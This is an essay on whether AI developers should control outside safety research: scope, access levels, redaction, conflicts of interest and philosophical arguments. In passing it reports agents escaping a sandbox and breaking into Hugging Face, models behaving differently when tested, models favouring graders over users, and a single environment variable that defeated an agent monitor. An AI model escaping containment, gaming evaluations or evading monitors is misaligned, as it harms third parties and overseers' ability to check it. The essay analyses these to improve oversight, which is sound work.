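# Who sets the agenda for AI safety research, and whether developers may restrict outside inquiry

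## The question, the parties and the means of control

In early December 2026 Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, complained on social media that OpenAI was interpreting his team's assignment too narrowly, as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI had invited Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to work inside the company. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

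A company that trains an advanced AI model is nearly always the first to study a safety concern about it, because nobody else has the model yet. The company also holds the records and negotiates the contracts that outsiders need to investigate the concern themselves. The question is whether studying the concern first gives the company any right to choose what outsiders study, limit what they see, or edit what they publish.

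Outside testing of this kind is new and mostly voluntary. Developers (companies that train and offer advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) have typically let evaluators query a version of a model through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts and receive answers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first such evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

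### The parties

Developers are the first to examine safety concerns about their own models or practices. This internal examination may or may not become public.

Outside evaluators are people or organisations that the developer does not employ, whether or not it invited them. METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits. Goodfire is a company with a platform for analysing the internals of models, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Testing and selling can overlap. The web page that carries Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also advertises Watcher, one of Apollo's products.

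Many academics study AI models without the developer's invitation, using the same accounts as any customer. Because the developer can close these accounts, some people propose a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from suspension or legal action if they follow stated rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safe harbors among the ways to learn more than developers disclose on their own.

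Governments also test models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, that the American and British government institutes had tested its o3 model before release, along with METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs. Funders, including developers, have a less visible influence because they decide whose work can happen. Anthropic runs a fellowship for outside researchers and supplies many of the mentors at MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

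The remaining party is everyone who bears the risk but has no part in these arrangements. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Charnock and colleagues also describe misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models entered the production systems of three organisations that had not agreed to take part. The legitimacy of a research process depends on whether people in that position have good reason to accept it and its results, whatever those results are.

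### What "we have already examined this" can mean

A developer that gives this answer to a critic may mean that it knows more about the matter than the critic does, that it should frame the question for whoever looks next, or that it is free to keep others out or limit what they do. Evidence for the first claim does not by itself establish either of the others, but people easily move from one to the next because the developer so often does know more.

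An example from Anthropic shows how much inside knowledge matters. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks there attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, so that monitoring would probably miss much of it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic already had that knowledge, but the person who found the flaw was an outsider who had been given access to it. This is only one case, but it suggests, if anything beyond the value of inside knowledge, that developers should share that knowledge with outside researchers.

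Anyone who claims the right to frame the question is claiming standing, which means that their position entitles them to a say in a decision. This claim needs a further premise, that whoever knows a system best will also ask the best questions about it, including questions about their own mistakes. The premise has some support, since an outsider who does not know what records exist may ask for things nobody can answer. But OpenAI's own reason for letting outsiders in counts against it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes that reason, which is to let assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated." A company cannot list the questions that would uncover failures it has not anticipated.

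Who sets the agenda depends largely on whether outsiders do claim testing or open inquiry. In claim testing, they check statements that the developer has formulated. These often come from a safety case, a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In open inquiry, the evaluator chooses the questions and may follow up on any finding. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) leans towards claim testing, since it presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* leans towards open inquiry, since METR wants to review a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse behaviour. Claim testing is useful for catching false claims, but it cannot show that the developer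 left out the most important one.

Developers have real reasons to keep others out, mainly security and trade secrets, but these reasons don't depend on whether the developer has studied the model's safety. If a certain kind of access could help a thief copy the model, it could do so either way. A company that wants to refuse access therefore has to justify secrecy on its own merits, without relying on its earlier research.

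### Four means of control

A developer can shape outside safety research in the same ways that someone selling a house can shape a survey. Even if the surveyor never lies, the seller can ask only about the roof, keep the cellar locked, choose a surveyor known to be easygoing, or strike out a paragraph before the buyer reads the report.

An evaluation starts with the choice of a question and a scope, meaning the models, systems, periods and questions that an agreement allows an evaluator to examine. Together with funding and access, these choices set the agenda by determining which questions anyone studies. METR's first assessment under OpenAI's November programme covers a single run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's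 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). METR sets its own priorities within the run, so outsiders can have considerable freedom even when they did not set the scope alone.

Limited access can narrow an evaluation even when nobody objects to the question. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they hit the usage cap before they can run large tests. Such limits may simply result from a hurried release schedule, but they still weaken the evaluation.

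Control through money or the choice of evaluators is harder to see from outside. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the visiting teams and can choose which employees the teams speak to. Vetting visitors is ordinary security practice, but the worry is that OpenAI could use the same veto to exclude someone inconvenient, and that an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable.

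Redaction, the removal of confidential information from a report before publication, differs from editorial control, the power to decide what the report says. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in July and August 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow right to redact, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator indicate whether a deletion is material to the conclusions. Without that indication, it is difficult to tell a narrow right to redact from a broad one.

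### Levels of access

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the standard argument that outside evaluators need more than black-box access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see the model's inner workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues build on that argument in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) by matching the level of access to the circumstances. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for evaluation. They think black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update to an existing model. For a large increase in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the result, they suggest the deepest level of access.

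Anyone with an account can query a public model. A single transcript can show that a harmful behaviour exists, but queries are a poor way to show that it does not. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sends 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of seeing no dangerous answers. Usage caps keep the sample small, and safety filters hide what the model could do without them. The model is also already on sale, so evaluators discover any danger only after the public has been exposed to it.

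At the next level of access, evaluators get versions with safeguards removed. Developers can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI describes giving cybersecurity and biosafety testers models both with and without safety measures. Testers can then compare the two to see whether a model refuses to help with, say, a dangerous virus or does not know how. Some evaluators also see the raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model produces before its answer, which helps to distinguish refusal or poor effort from inability. Evaluators are still limited to prompts and outputs, however, and Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access. Results depend on how skilfully the evaluator prompts. A model that can deceive and can recognise a test might also look harmless during evaluation and behave differently in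 use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Removing the filters does not address this problem, and Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need to see inside models because of it.

The next kinds of access are to training checkpoints and model internals. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. Evaluators can only query it, so it is also black-box access in the January scheme, but a series of checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared, which the finished model cannot. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions.

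Access to a model's internals allows different methods. With "grey-box" access, an evaluator might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the example above, an evaluator who knew which dangerous answer to look for could multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the figure of one in 10,000, without waiting for the model to produce the answer. Fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's own data, can bring out abilities that prompts miss, so it gives a firmer upper limit on what the model can do. "White-box" access adds a full view of the activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it runs, and of the gradients, which show how the output would shift with small changes to those numbers or to the model itself. Evaluators can then look for internal signs of lying or alter the model's internal state during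 a test.

The security objection is also strongest here. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and gradients might help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think developers can reduce it, for instance by letting evaluators run such tests through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers. Not every developer controls this access. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as having published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of their frontier models, so anyone with enough hardware could study those models' internals.

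Information and time matter at each of these levels. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK government's institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is somewhat helpful, but METR could not check the claim against the results themselves.

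Even complete access to a model reveals little about the company that runs it, such as which permissions its agents have or whether anybody reads the alerts. To learn these things, evaluators need access to the company's internal systems, staff and records. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access to all three. Employee-like access, the standard that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September, means access comparable to that of the developer's own staff who study the same risk. Evaluators in this position can interview the engineers who built a safeguard, request more records when something looks odd, and compare what the company told them with what they observe.

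Outside assessors embedded at a developer can see only what the developer gives them access to, and only while they are there. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two groups could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In November Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR that none of the four new assessors had access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

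## Arguments for and against giving the developer a special say

A developer can give reasons other than hiding bad news for wanting a special say in outside research. Its staff know the system best and have already done some of the work. They hold information that could hurt people if it got out. The company owns the model and may have to answer in court if the product does harm. These are good reasons, but it still needs to be settled whether they show only that the developer knows more than its critics, or also that it should frame the questions or keep people out.

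### Knowledge of the system

The people who trained a model know things about it that outsiders can't easily learn by testing, such as what went into the training data, which unwanted behaviors they tried to train away, and which odd results turned out to be bugs in a test. Bommasani and colleagues credit developers with "distinctive insights and expertise" and want policy to draw on it. But they also want independent checks on what developers claim, an approach they call "trust but verify".

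Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, gives some support to the view that this expertise also entitles the developer to frame the questions. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compared research to a group of people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If they share out the pieces and work separately, they get almost nowhere, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do far better at a single table, where everyone sees each piece go in and looks for the next one, and nobody needs to direct them. Polanyi thought the group does best when each step is "decided upon by the person most competent to do so", and for many questions about a new model that person works for the developer.

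But the helpers in Polanyi's puzzle make quick progress only because they can see one another's work. Scientists do this through published results, and Polanyi expected research to come to a standstill if they could not learn of each other's findings. A developer that keeps its findings to itself withdraws from this cooperation. Polanyi also opposed putting anyone in charge, because that would limit the group to the abilities of the person directing it. A developer that knows one part of the problem best has a good claim to work on that part, but this doesn't entitle it to decide what everyone else studies.

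Polanyi was writing about academic science and explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories. He was arguing against British scientists who wanted to plan research for the public good, not against companies. So his argument carries over to AI safety only where the work resembles discovery. He contrasts his jigsaw puzzle example with women shelling peas, who would shell just as many in separate rooms. Running a fixed list of 10,000 dangerous requests past a filter is like shelling peas, and letting the developer divide up that work does little harm. Looking for a failure that nobody has thought of is more like the puzzle, where helpers need to see each other's progress.

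The developer's knowledge of its system is a good reason to listen to its views on how research is framed. For example, the developer can warn an evaluator that a proposed test will measure the wrong thing. But this knowledge does not justify keeping outsiders out, because the developer could explain the system to them.

### Duplicated work

Skilled evaluators are scarce, and engineers who explain a system to visitors have less time to fix it. If the developer has already run a test properly, having three outside groups repeat it looks wasteful. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues want California to align any disclosure rules with those of other jurisdictions so that companies do not face the same burden twice.

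This is a fair argument for letting the developer influence the order of work, but only if outsiders can find out what the developer has done. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47% for risks and 31% for measures against those risks. Scores may have changed since, but any outsider who cannot see how a developer ran a test has to repeat it or take the result on trust.

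Polanyi also thought that even if every helper had a full copy of the same jigsaw puzzle, a team working separately would hardly do better than its best member working alone. His remedy was to let the helpers watch each other, which for a developer would mean publishing its methods and results.

Polanyi also had reason to doubt that planning can eliminate gaps and overlaps in research. In 1945 a British funding committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could even out their research. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result "vague and trivial". The chemists recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody brought this to Polanyi's notice at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. This is only one episode, and Polanyi, who recounts it, opposed the plan. Still, if eminent scientists with no product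 to sell had trouble identifying neglected questions, a developer probably won't find it easy to identify them for its own model.

### Dangerous information and trade secrets

The best argument for excluding outside researchers is that some information is harmful in the wrong hands. If a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, a report that explains how to get that help is dangerous. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A rival could save months of work by learning how a developer sets up its training runs, and a company that expected visiting researchers to leak those details would have good reason not to invite any.

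Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue for outside audits but think many safety and security details are confidential for legitimate reasons and often should remain so. However, they deny that confidentiality requires keeping auditors out. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. An AI company could let only some members of an audit team read the most sensitive material, on its own premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while directors, executives and sometimes regulators would see the full version. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more business if companies took this advice, but the comparison with financial auditors is still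 a good one.

Uninvited researchers are a harder problem because the developer hasn't vetted them. Someone who coaxes a model into giving weapon instructions may be studying the weakness or may want the instructions, and the company can't easily tell which. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, concede that telling them apart is the challenge for their proposal. But they also point out that rules against probing can discourage honest researchers from investigating the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. Their safe harbor would cover only people who obey the law and follow strict rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The developer could then require researchers to handle their findings carefully without choosing who does the research.

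Danger can justify keeping particular people away from particular material. It justifies control over the research question itself only in rare cases, when investigating the question would itself create the danger, as it might if an evaluator wanted to train a model to be better at designing viruses. Someone other than the developer also needs to be able to check what counts as dangerous, since a company will be tempted to label embarrassing facts as dangerous.

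### Ownership, contracts and legal responsibility

A developer builds the model, pays for the computers that run it and can decide who uses it. An evaluator who signs an agreement with a narrow scope has accepted that scope. These arguments directly support restricting outside inquiry, and in law they may often be decisive. But they apply equally to a developer with something to hide, so a developer's legal power to refuse is little evidence that it had a good reason.

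Ownership also gives AI developers more control than most manufacturers have. A carmaker owns its designs, but anyone who buys the car can drive it into a wall and publish what happened. Many advanced AI models stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a customer's test halfway through. It would be odd if the public had a weaker claim to independent testing merely because of how a company delivers its product. The argument from contract also has a gap, because an agreement binds only the people who sign it, and Hugging Face had signed nothing when OpenAI's agents broke in.

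Legal responsibility gives the developer a better argument. A company that will have to pay for a flaw has reason to look for it, and it cannot answer an accusation it hasn't read. This supports a right to see findings before publication and respond to them. Brundage and colleagues would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions.

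The developer's responsibility for its models is a weaker argument for letting it frame the research questions, because liability can discourage a company from investigating risks as well as encourage it. A written finding that a model is dangerous might later help prove in court that the company knew, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. Liability also motivates a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a failure could do more damage than that, other people bear the rest of the risk.

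### Conflicts of interest

The main argument against giving the developer a special say is that it profits when its model is found safe. It can release a model that passes a test, but a failure may set it back months. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. Developers can reply that nobody has more to lose from an unsafe product. That may be true in the long run, but the release date is close while a disaster is uncertain, and Bommasani and colleagues note that competitive pressure may discourage companies from taking part in safety frameworks.

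An interest of this kind can distort research without anybody lying. In *Bias and values in scientific research*, the philosopher Wilholt (2009) asked when such influence makes research bad as research, and not merely ethically dubious. This is hard to answer because every test trades false alarms against missed dangers. If scientists call chemicals toxic on slight evidence, they will condemn some harmless ones, but if they demand overwhelming evidence, people will be poisoned in the meantime. Scientists cannot decide how much evidence to require from the evidence alone, since that depends on how bad each mistake would be. A manufacturer could therefore say that it isn't biased and just weighs the two mistakes differently.

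Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, retells two of Wilholt's cases. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics, is toxic because it resembles the hormone oestrogen. Industry-funded experiments kept finding it harmless, but they used a strain of rats that does not respond to oestrogen. In the other case, a chemical manufacturers' association funded a study in which the epidemiologist Richard Doll reassessed the deaths linked to vinyl chloride, which is also used to make plastics. He left out every brain cancer, for the cautious-sounding reason that only the review he was criticising had linked brain cancer to the chemical and nobody had tested that link independently.

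Wilholt answers that researchers need shared standards so that they can trust results they have not checked themselves. Several standards might work, just as traffic can keep to the left or the right, but everyone has to follow the same one. On this view, research is biased when someone breaks the community's standard to make a preferred result more likely. The rat experiments fit that description. So would a safety test in which a developer used only prompts it knew its model handled well, if the field had a standard against doing so.

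In AI safety there is often no such standard to break, as OpenAI says of embedded assessments. This makes Ohnesorge's objection to Wilholt especially relevant. Ohnesorge argues that industry can also shape the standards, so researchers may follow a bad one faithfully and never count as biased. He would accept conventions provisionally and criticise them when the evidence shows they work badly. AI developers are now helping to write their field's conventions, for instance in the playbook for outside evaluations that OpenAI published this year. They have useful experience to contribute, but if they write the rules mostly by themselves, others will find it difficult to accuse them later of breaking those rules.

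Developers can fairly reply that outsiders have interests too. An evaluator who depends on contracts may go easy on the company, while one funded by donors worried about AI has some reason to find something worrying. Academics need striking results, and funders tend to pay for research on the risks they already believe in. Bommasani and colleagues say that policy has to align the incentives of auditors as well as companies. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that people moving between auditing and the industry observe a waiting period, and that terms of engagement be standardised so companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

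The reply shows that nobody deserves blind trust, but it does not justify giving the developer a special say. Outsiders with different funders have different interests, so they are less likely to all make the same convenient mistake, though this doesn't apply to evaluators who all depend on the developer. The developer can also usually rebut a mistaken outside finding because it has the records, whereas outsiders cannot respond to a finding the developer never published. Sometimes a company could clear its name only by revealing a secret. This is a real drawback of outside scrutiny, but it is also a reason to let someone independent read the records in confidence.

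### Shared blind spots

Even an honest team misses things, and people who built a system together are likely to miss the same things. The philosopher Helen Longino attributes objectivity to communities and their procedures more than to individuals, because a lone researcher has no good way to notice her own assumptions. In *The Fate of Knowledge* she gives four norms for effective criticism. Criticism needs public venues. People have to respond to it, changing their views where it is sound. Critics and defenders need some shared standards. Finally, they should have equal intellectual authority, "tempered" by differences in ability and education.

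A developer's expertise gives it some authority under the last of these norms, but its ownership of the model does not. Internal research has more trouble meeting the others. An unpublished study has no public venue for criticism, and an employee who criticises it may depend on the people who wrote it for her job. The outsiders who tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents were in a better position, though the wider community could not examine most of what they found. The duty to respond also applies to outsiders, so someone who keeps repeating an accusation after the developer has rebutted it is not engaging in the kind of criticism Longino wants.

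One objection to these norms is that they would oblige a developer to engage with every crank and enemy. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, raises a sharper version: Longino's account appears to require communities to cultivate racist and sexist scientists. Longino's defenders usually answer that such people fail to take up criticism. Hicks thinks this misses what is objectionable about them, and that their odious moral views are reason enough to marginalise them. A developer could use the same reasoning to shut out someone who wants to build a weapon, but not a researcher who merely expects to find the product unsafe.

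Polanyi thought that science needs gatekeepers against cranks, such as the referees who keep unsound papers out of journals. But he described their authority as "established between scientists, not above them." On that view, competent peers should be the ones to turn a crank away, not the company he is criticising.

It remains unclear how many kinds of critic a community needs. In *The Third Way*, Kitcher (2002) found Longino's positive account interesting and fruitful but her favoured version of pluralism unclear. For AI safety, the number of evaluators matters less than whether they think differently from one another. Ten groups whose staff all learned the work from the same few companies might contribute little more than one such group would.

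### The people who bear the risk

The critics in Longino's account are mostly other researchers. Philip Kitcher asked in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) what say everyone else should have. He calls science "well-ordered" when its agenda matches the one citizens would choose in an ideal discussion. Dale Jamieson described the steps of that discussion in *Science's Social Responsibility*, a 2002 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. People with different preferences learn the relevant facts, take account of one another's wishes and revise their own. They say which problems matter to them and how much. Impartial experts then estimate how likely research is to deliver what people want, a disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas, and the citizens vote. Kitcher requires only that real decisions match the outcome of this discussion, not that anyone actually hold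 it. Jung, Kaiser and Seide quote a later formulation, in which the choice of problems "would be endorsed by an ideal conversation, embodying all human points of view".

Longino's *Science and the Common Good* summarises Kitcher's idea as public control over the research agenda and applications, but not over methods. A developer's knowledge bears on how to run a test and what it is likely to reveal, although a developer is not impartial, as Kitcher's experts are. That knowledge has no special bearing on whether people should worry more about AI-designed viruses or about chatbots that encourage self-harm. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside these companies bear the risks of systems they have little ability to scrutinise or contest. People who did not choose to run a risk have a claim to have their questions about it investigated, even if the answers turn out to be reassuring.

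Kitcher was trying to avoid both "vulgar democracy", in which research policy follows whatever citizens want, and "elitism", in which the scientific establishment or its funders decide. Polanyi would not have accepted this compromise, since he gave "no part to the popular will" in the pursuit of excellence and trusted an invisible hand to coordinate scientists. Jamieson calls such invisible-hand arguments self-serving and notes that business executives and defence lawyers use them too. Polanyi and Kitcher disagree about the public's role, but neither gives a company with a stake in the research the right to choose other people's questions.

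A more damaging objection to Kitcher is that nobody can know what an ideal conversation would conclude, so a developer and its critics could each claim that it would favour them. Kitcher has since suggested citizen juries, small representative groups whom scientists would tutor and take behind the scenes, which might at least give an approximate answer. Even so, Jamieson complains in Issues in Science and Technology that the book leaves unclear how the ideal would work for privately sponsored research and patents. *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* also finds the ideal limited as a guide to today's commercial science. The ideal can't settle which records an AI company must hand over, but it does support a more modest conclusion, that if the people at risk have no way to raise questions, they would be unlikely to endorse the resulting agenda.

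### Claim testing and open inquiry

These arguments bear on the practical choice of what to ask an evaluator to do. Suppose a developer wants AI agents to write code inside the company, and claims in its safety case that the agents cannot do serious damage there. It supports this with two narrower claims, that a monitor flags nearly all harmful actions and that staff stop an agent soon enough after an alert. It gives test results and logs as evidence for each. An evaluator doing claim testing asks whether the evidence supports the narrower claims, and whether those claims, if true, would establish the main one.

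A safety case lets the developer set the initial terms by choosing the main claim, breaking it into parts and proposing what counts as safe enough. There is a good reason to allow this, because the developer then has to produce positive evidence of safety. Without a safety case, critics have to show that the system is dangerous, using far less information than the company has, and the release goes ahead if they fail. If the developer has never measured how quickly staff react to alerts, its safety case fails at that step, and no outsider needs to prove that a slow reaction would lead to disaster. The developer also has to make claims specific enough to be shown wrong.

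However, a developer bears a real burden of proof only if someone outside the company can find its safety case inadequate, and if the company would then withhold the model.

Claim testing can also miss an important risk even when it is done perfectly. In the example, the evaluator might confirm every claim but never check whether the agents were putting insecure code into products that customers use, because the main claim concerned damage inside the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole system or organisation from a part of it.

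Calling a system "safe enough" also involves choosing how much error to accept, which is the choice Wilholt discusses. A monitor that misses one harmful action in a hundred might satisfy the company but alarm its neighbours. Ohnesorge describes a proposal by the philosopher Gregor Betz that scientists should report their uncertainty instead of making such judgments. A developer could do this by publishing the miss rate and letting others decide whether it is acceptable. That would help, though someone would still have chosen to measure misses rather than something else.

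Open inquiry can find what the safety case left out, but it is hard to know when it is finished. If an evaluator follows her curiosity for a month and finds nothing, it may be unclear what she has ruled out. A developer can also reasonably fear that outsiders who search its files without a specific question will always find something that looks odd to them.

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that even experts are bad at predicting which questions will matter. Polanyi recalled that when the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity came up on a BBC programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Most safety evaluations are more modest in scope, but they also depend on someone guessing where to look.

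Brundage and colleagues would combine the two approaches by having auditors verify the company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. The auditors could define their own measures and adjust the scope as issues came up. Under an arrangement like this, a developer that has already examined a problem can fairly ask outsiders to start with its safety case, but not to limit their inquiry to it.

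### A hypothetical example

To illustrate how much an outside test might add, suppose that 20% of new AI systems have a serious flaw, and that the test flags 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 would be flawed and 800 sound. The test would catch 160 of the flawed systems and miss the other 40. It would also wrongly flag 80 sound systems and pass the remaining 720.

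If the developer reports honestly, the chance that a system with a clean report is flawed is

40 ÷ (40 + 720) = 5.3%.

Now suppose that the developer reports half of all adverse results as clean. It might do this without lying, if its staff persuade themselves that the alarms are false. But 160 of the 240 alarms are real, so they will be wrong two times out of three. Clean reports now cover 40 + 80 = 120 flawed systems and 720 + 40 = 760 sound ones, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

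120 ÷ (120 + 760) = 13.6%.

An outsider then repeats the test. If the test always gives the same result on the same system and the outsider honestly reports a clean result, the developer's result must also have been clean, so the chance of a flaw goes back to 40 ÷ 760, or 5.3%.

Suppose instead that the outsider runs a different test, equally good, whose errors are independent of those in the developer's test. It passes 20% of the 120 flawed systems, which is 24, and 90% of the 760 sound ones, which is 684. After a clean result the chance of a flaw is

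24 ÷ (24 + 684) = 3.4%.

The table also includes the case in which the developer was honest all along. In that case, the independent test passes 8 of the 40 flawed systems and 648 of the 720 sound ones, so 1.2% of the systems that pass (8 of 656) are flawed.

| Chance of a serious flaw after | Developer reports honestly | Developer reports half of adverse results as clean |
|---|---|---|
| the developer's clean report alone | 5.3% | 13.6% |
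| a clean repeat of the same test by an outsider | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| a clean result on an independent test by an outsider | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The fall from 13.6% to 5.3% comes entirely from honest reporting, because repeating the developer's test reveals nothing new about the system. Using a different method lowers the figure further, to 3.4%. If the developer was honest, repeating the test gains nothing, and the complaint about duplicated work is correct. A different method still helps in that case, lowering the figure from 5.3% to 1.2%.

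With two independent tests, 19% of sound systems (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) set off at least one alarm, compared with 10% for a single test, so developers are right to expect more false accusations and delays from the extra test. Full independence is also hard to achieve. An outsider who borrows the developer's tools and assumptions will repeat some of its errors, and the answer will then lie between 3.4% and 5.3%. Neither test provides evidence about kinds of flaws it was not designed to find.

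### What the arguments cannot settle

The case for repeating the test depends heavily on the invented figure of one half. If the developer reported only one adverse result in ten as clean, its clean report would leave a 7.1% chance of a flaw (56 ÷ 784), close to the figure for honest reporting, and repeating the same test would hardly be worthwhile. The strength of the case for outside testing therefore depends on how often insiders miss serious problems and how often they withhold the ones they find. The developer's case for excluding outsiders depends on how often outside access has leaked a secret, helped an attacker or led to the publication of dangerous instructions.

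Withheld findings and leaks are both difficult to count, because outsiders don't see findings that a company successfully withholds, and a company that has suffered a leak may not want to publicize it.

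## Who funds, staffs and publishes AI safety research

Several groups have tried to measure companies' influence over AI research by counting papers, grants and jobs, which are easier to count than withheld findings. Their results depend heavily on what they count. A 2023 study in *Science* highlighted industry's growing share of the field. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used a narrower measure, the funders acknowledged in papers. It examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that companies had funded about 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies had funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022. An earlier study cited in that paper looked for any financial tie between an author and a big technology company, and found one in 59% of papers about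 the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals.

A company's own staff usually have no grant to acknowledge, so the 10% figure leaves out much of the research that companies pay for. The 59% figure probably includes people whose ties did not affect what they wrote. Neither figure is specific to safety research.

### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety papers directly. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and so on) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. To find the papers on safety and reliability, they first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", which removed about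 half. They then used an OpenAI language model to select 1,178 of the rest and assign each to one of eight topics. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the researchers split the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

On this basis the companies published 255 safety papers and the universities 438. Safety made up about one in six of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with about one in eight of the universities'. The average company paper on generative AI also had more citations, 78 against 22 for a university paper. Citations suggest whose questions other researchers take up, though they don't measure quality.

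The companies wrote mostly about alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and about testing and evaluation, most of it before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Few company papers dealt with policy, AI agents or the effects of models already in use.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, including those not about safety, for keywords from high-stakes areas. They found these keywords in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, with percentages calculated from their totals of 3,578 university and 1,527 company papers.

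| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
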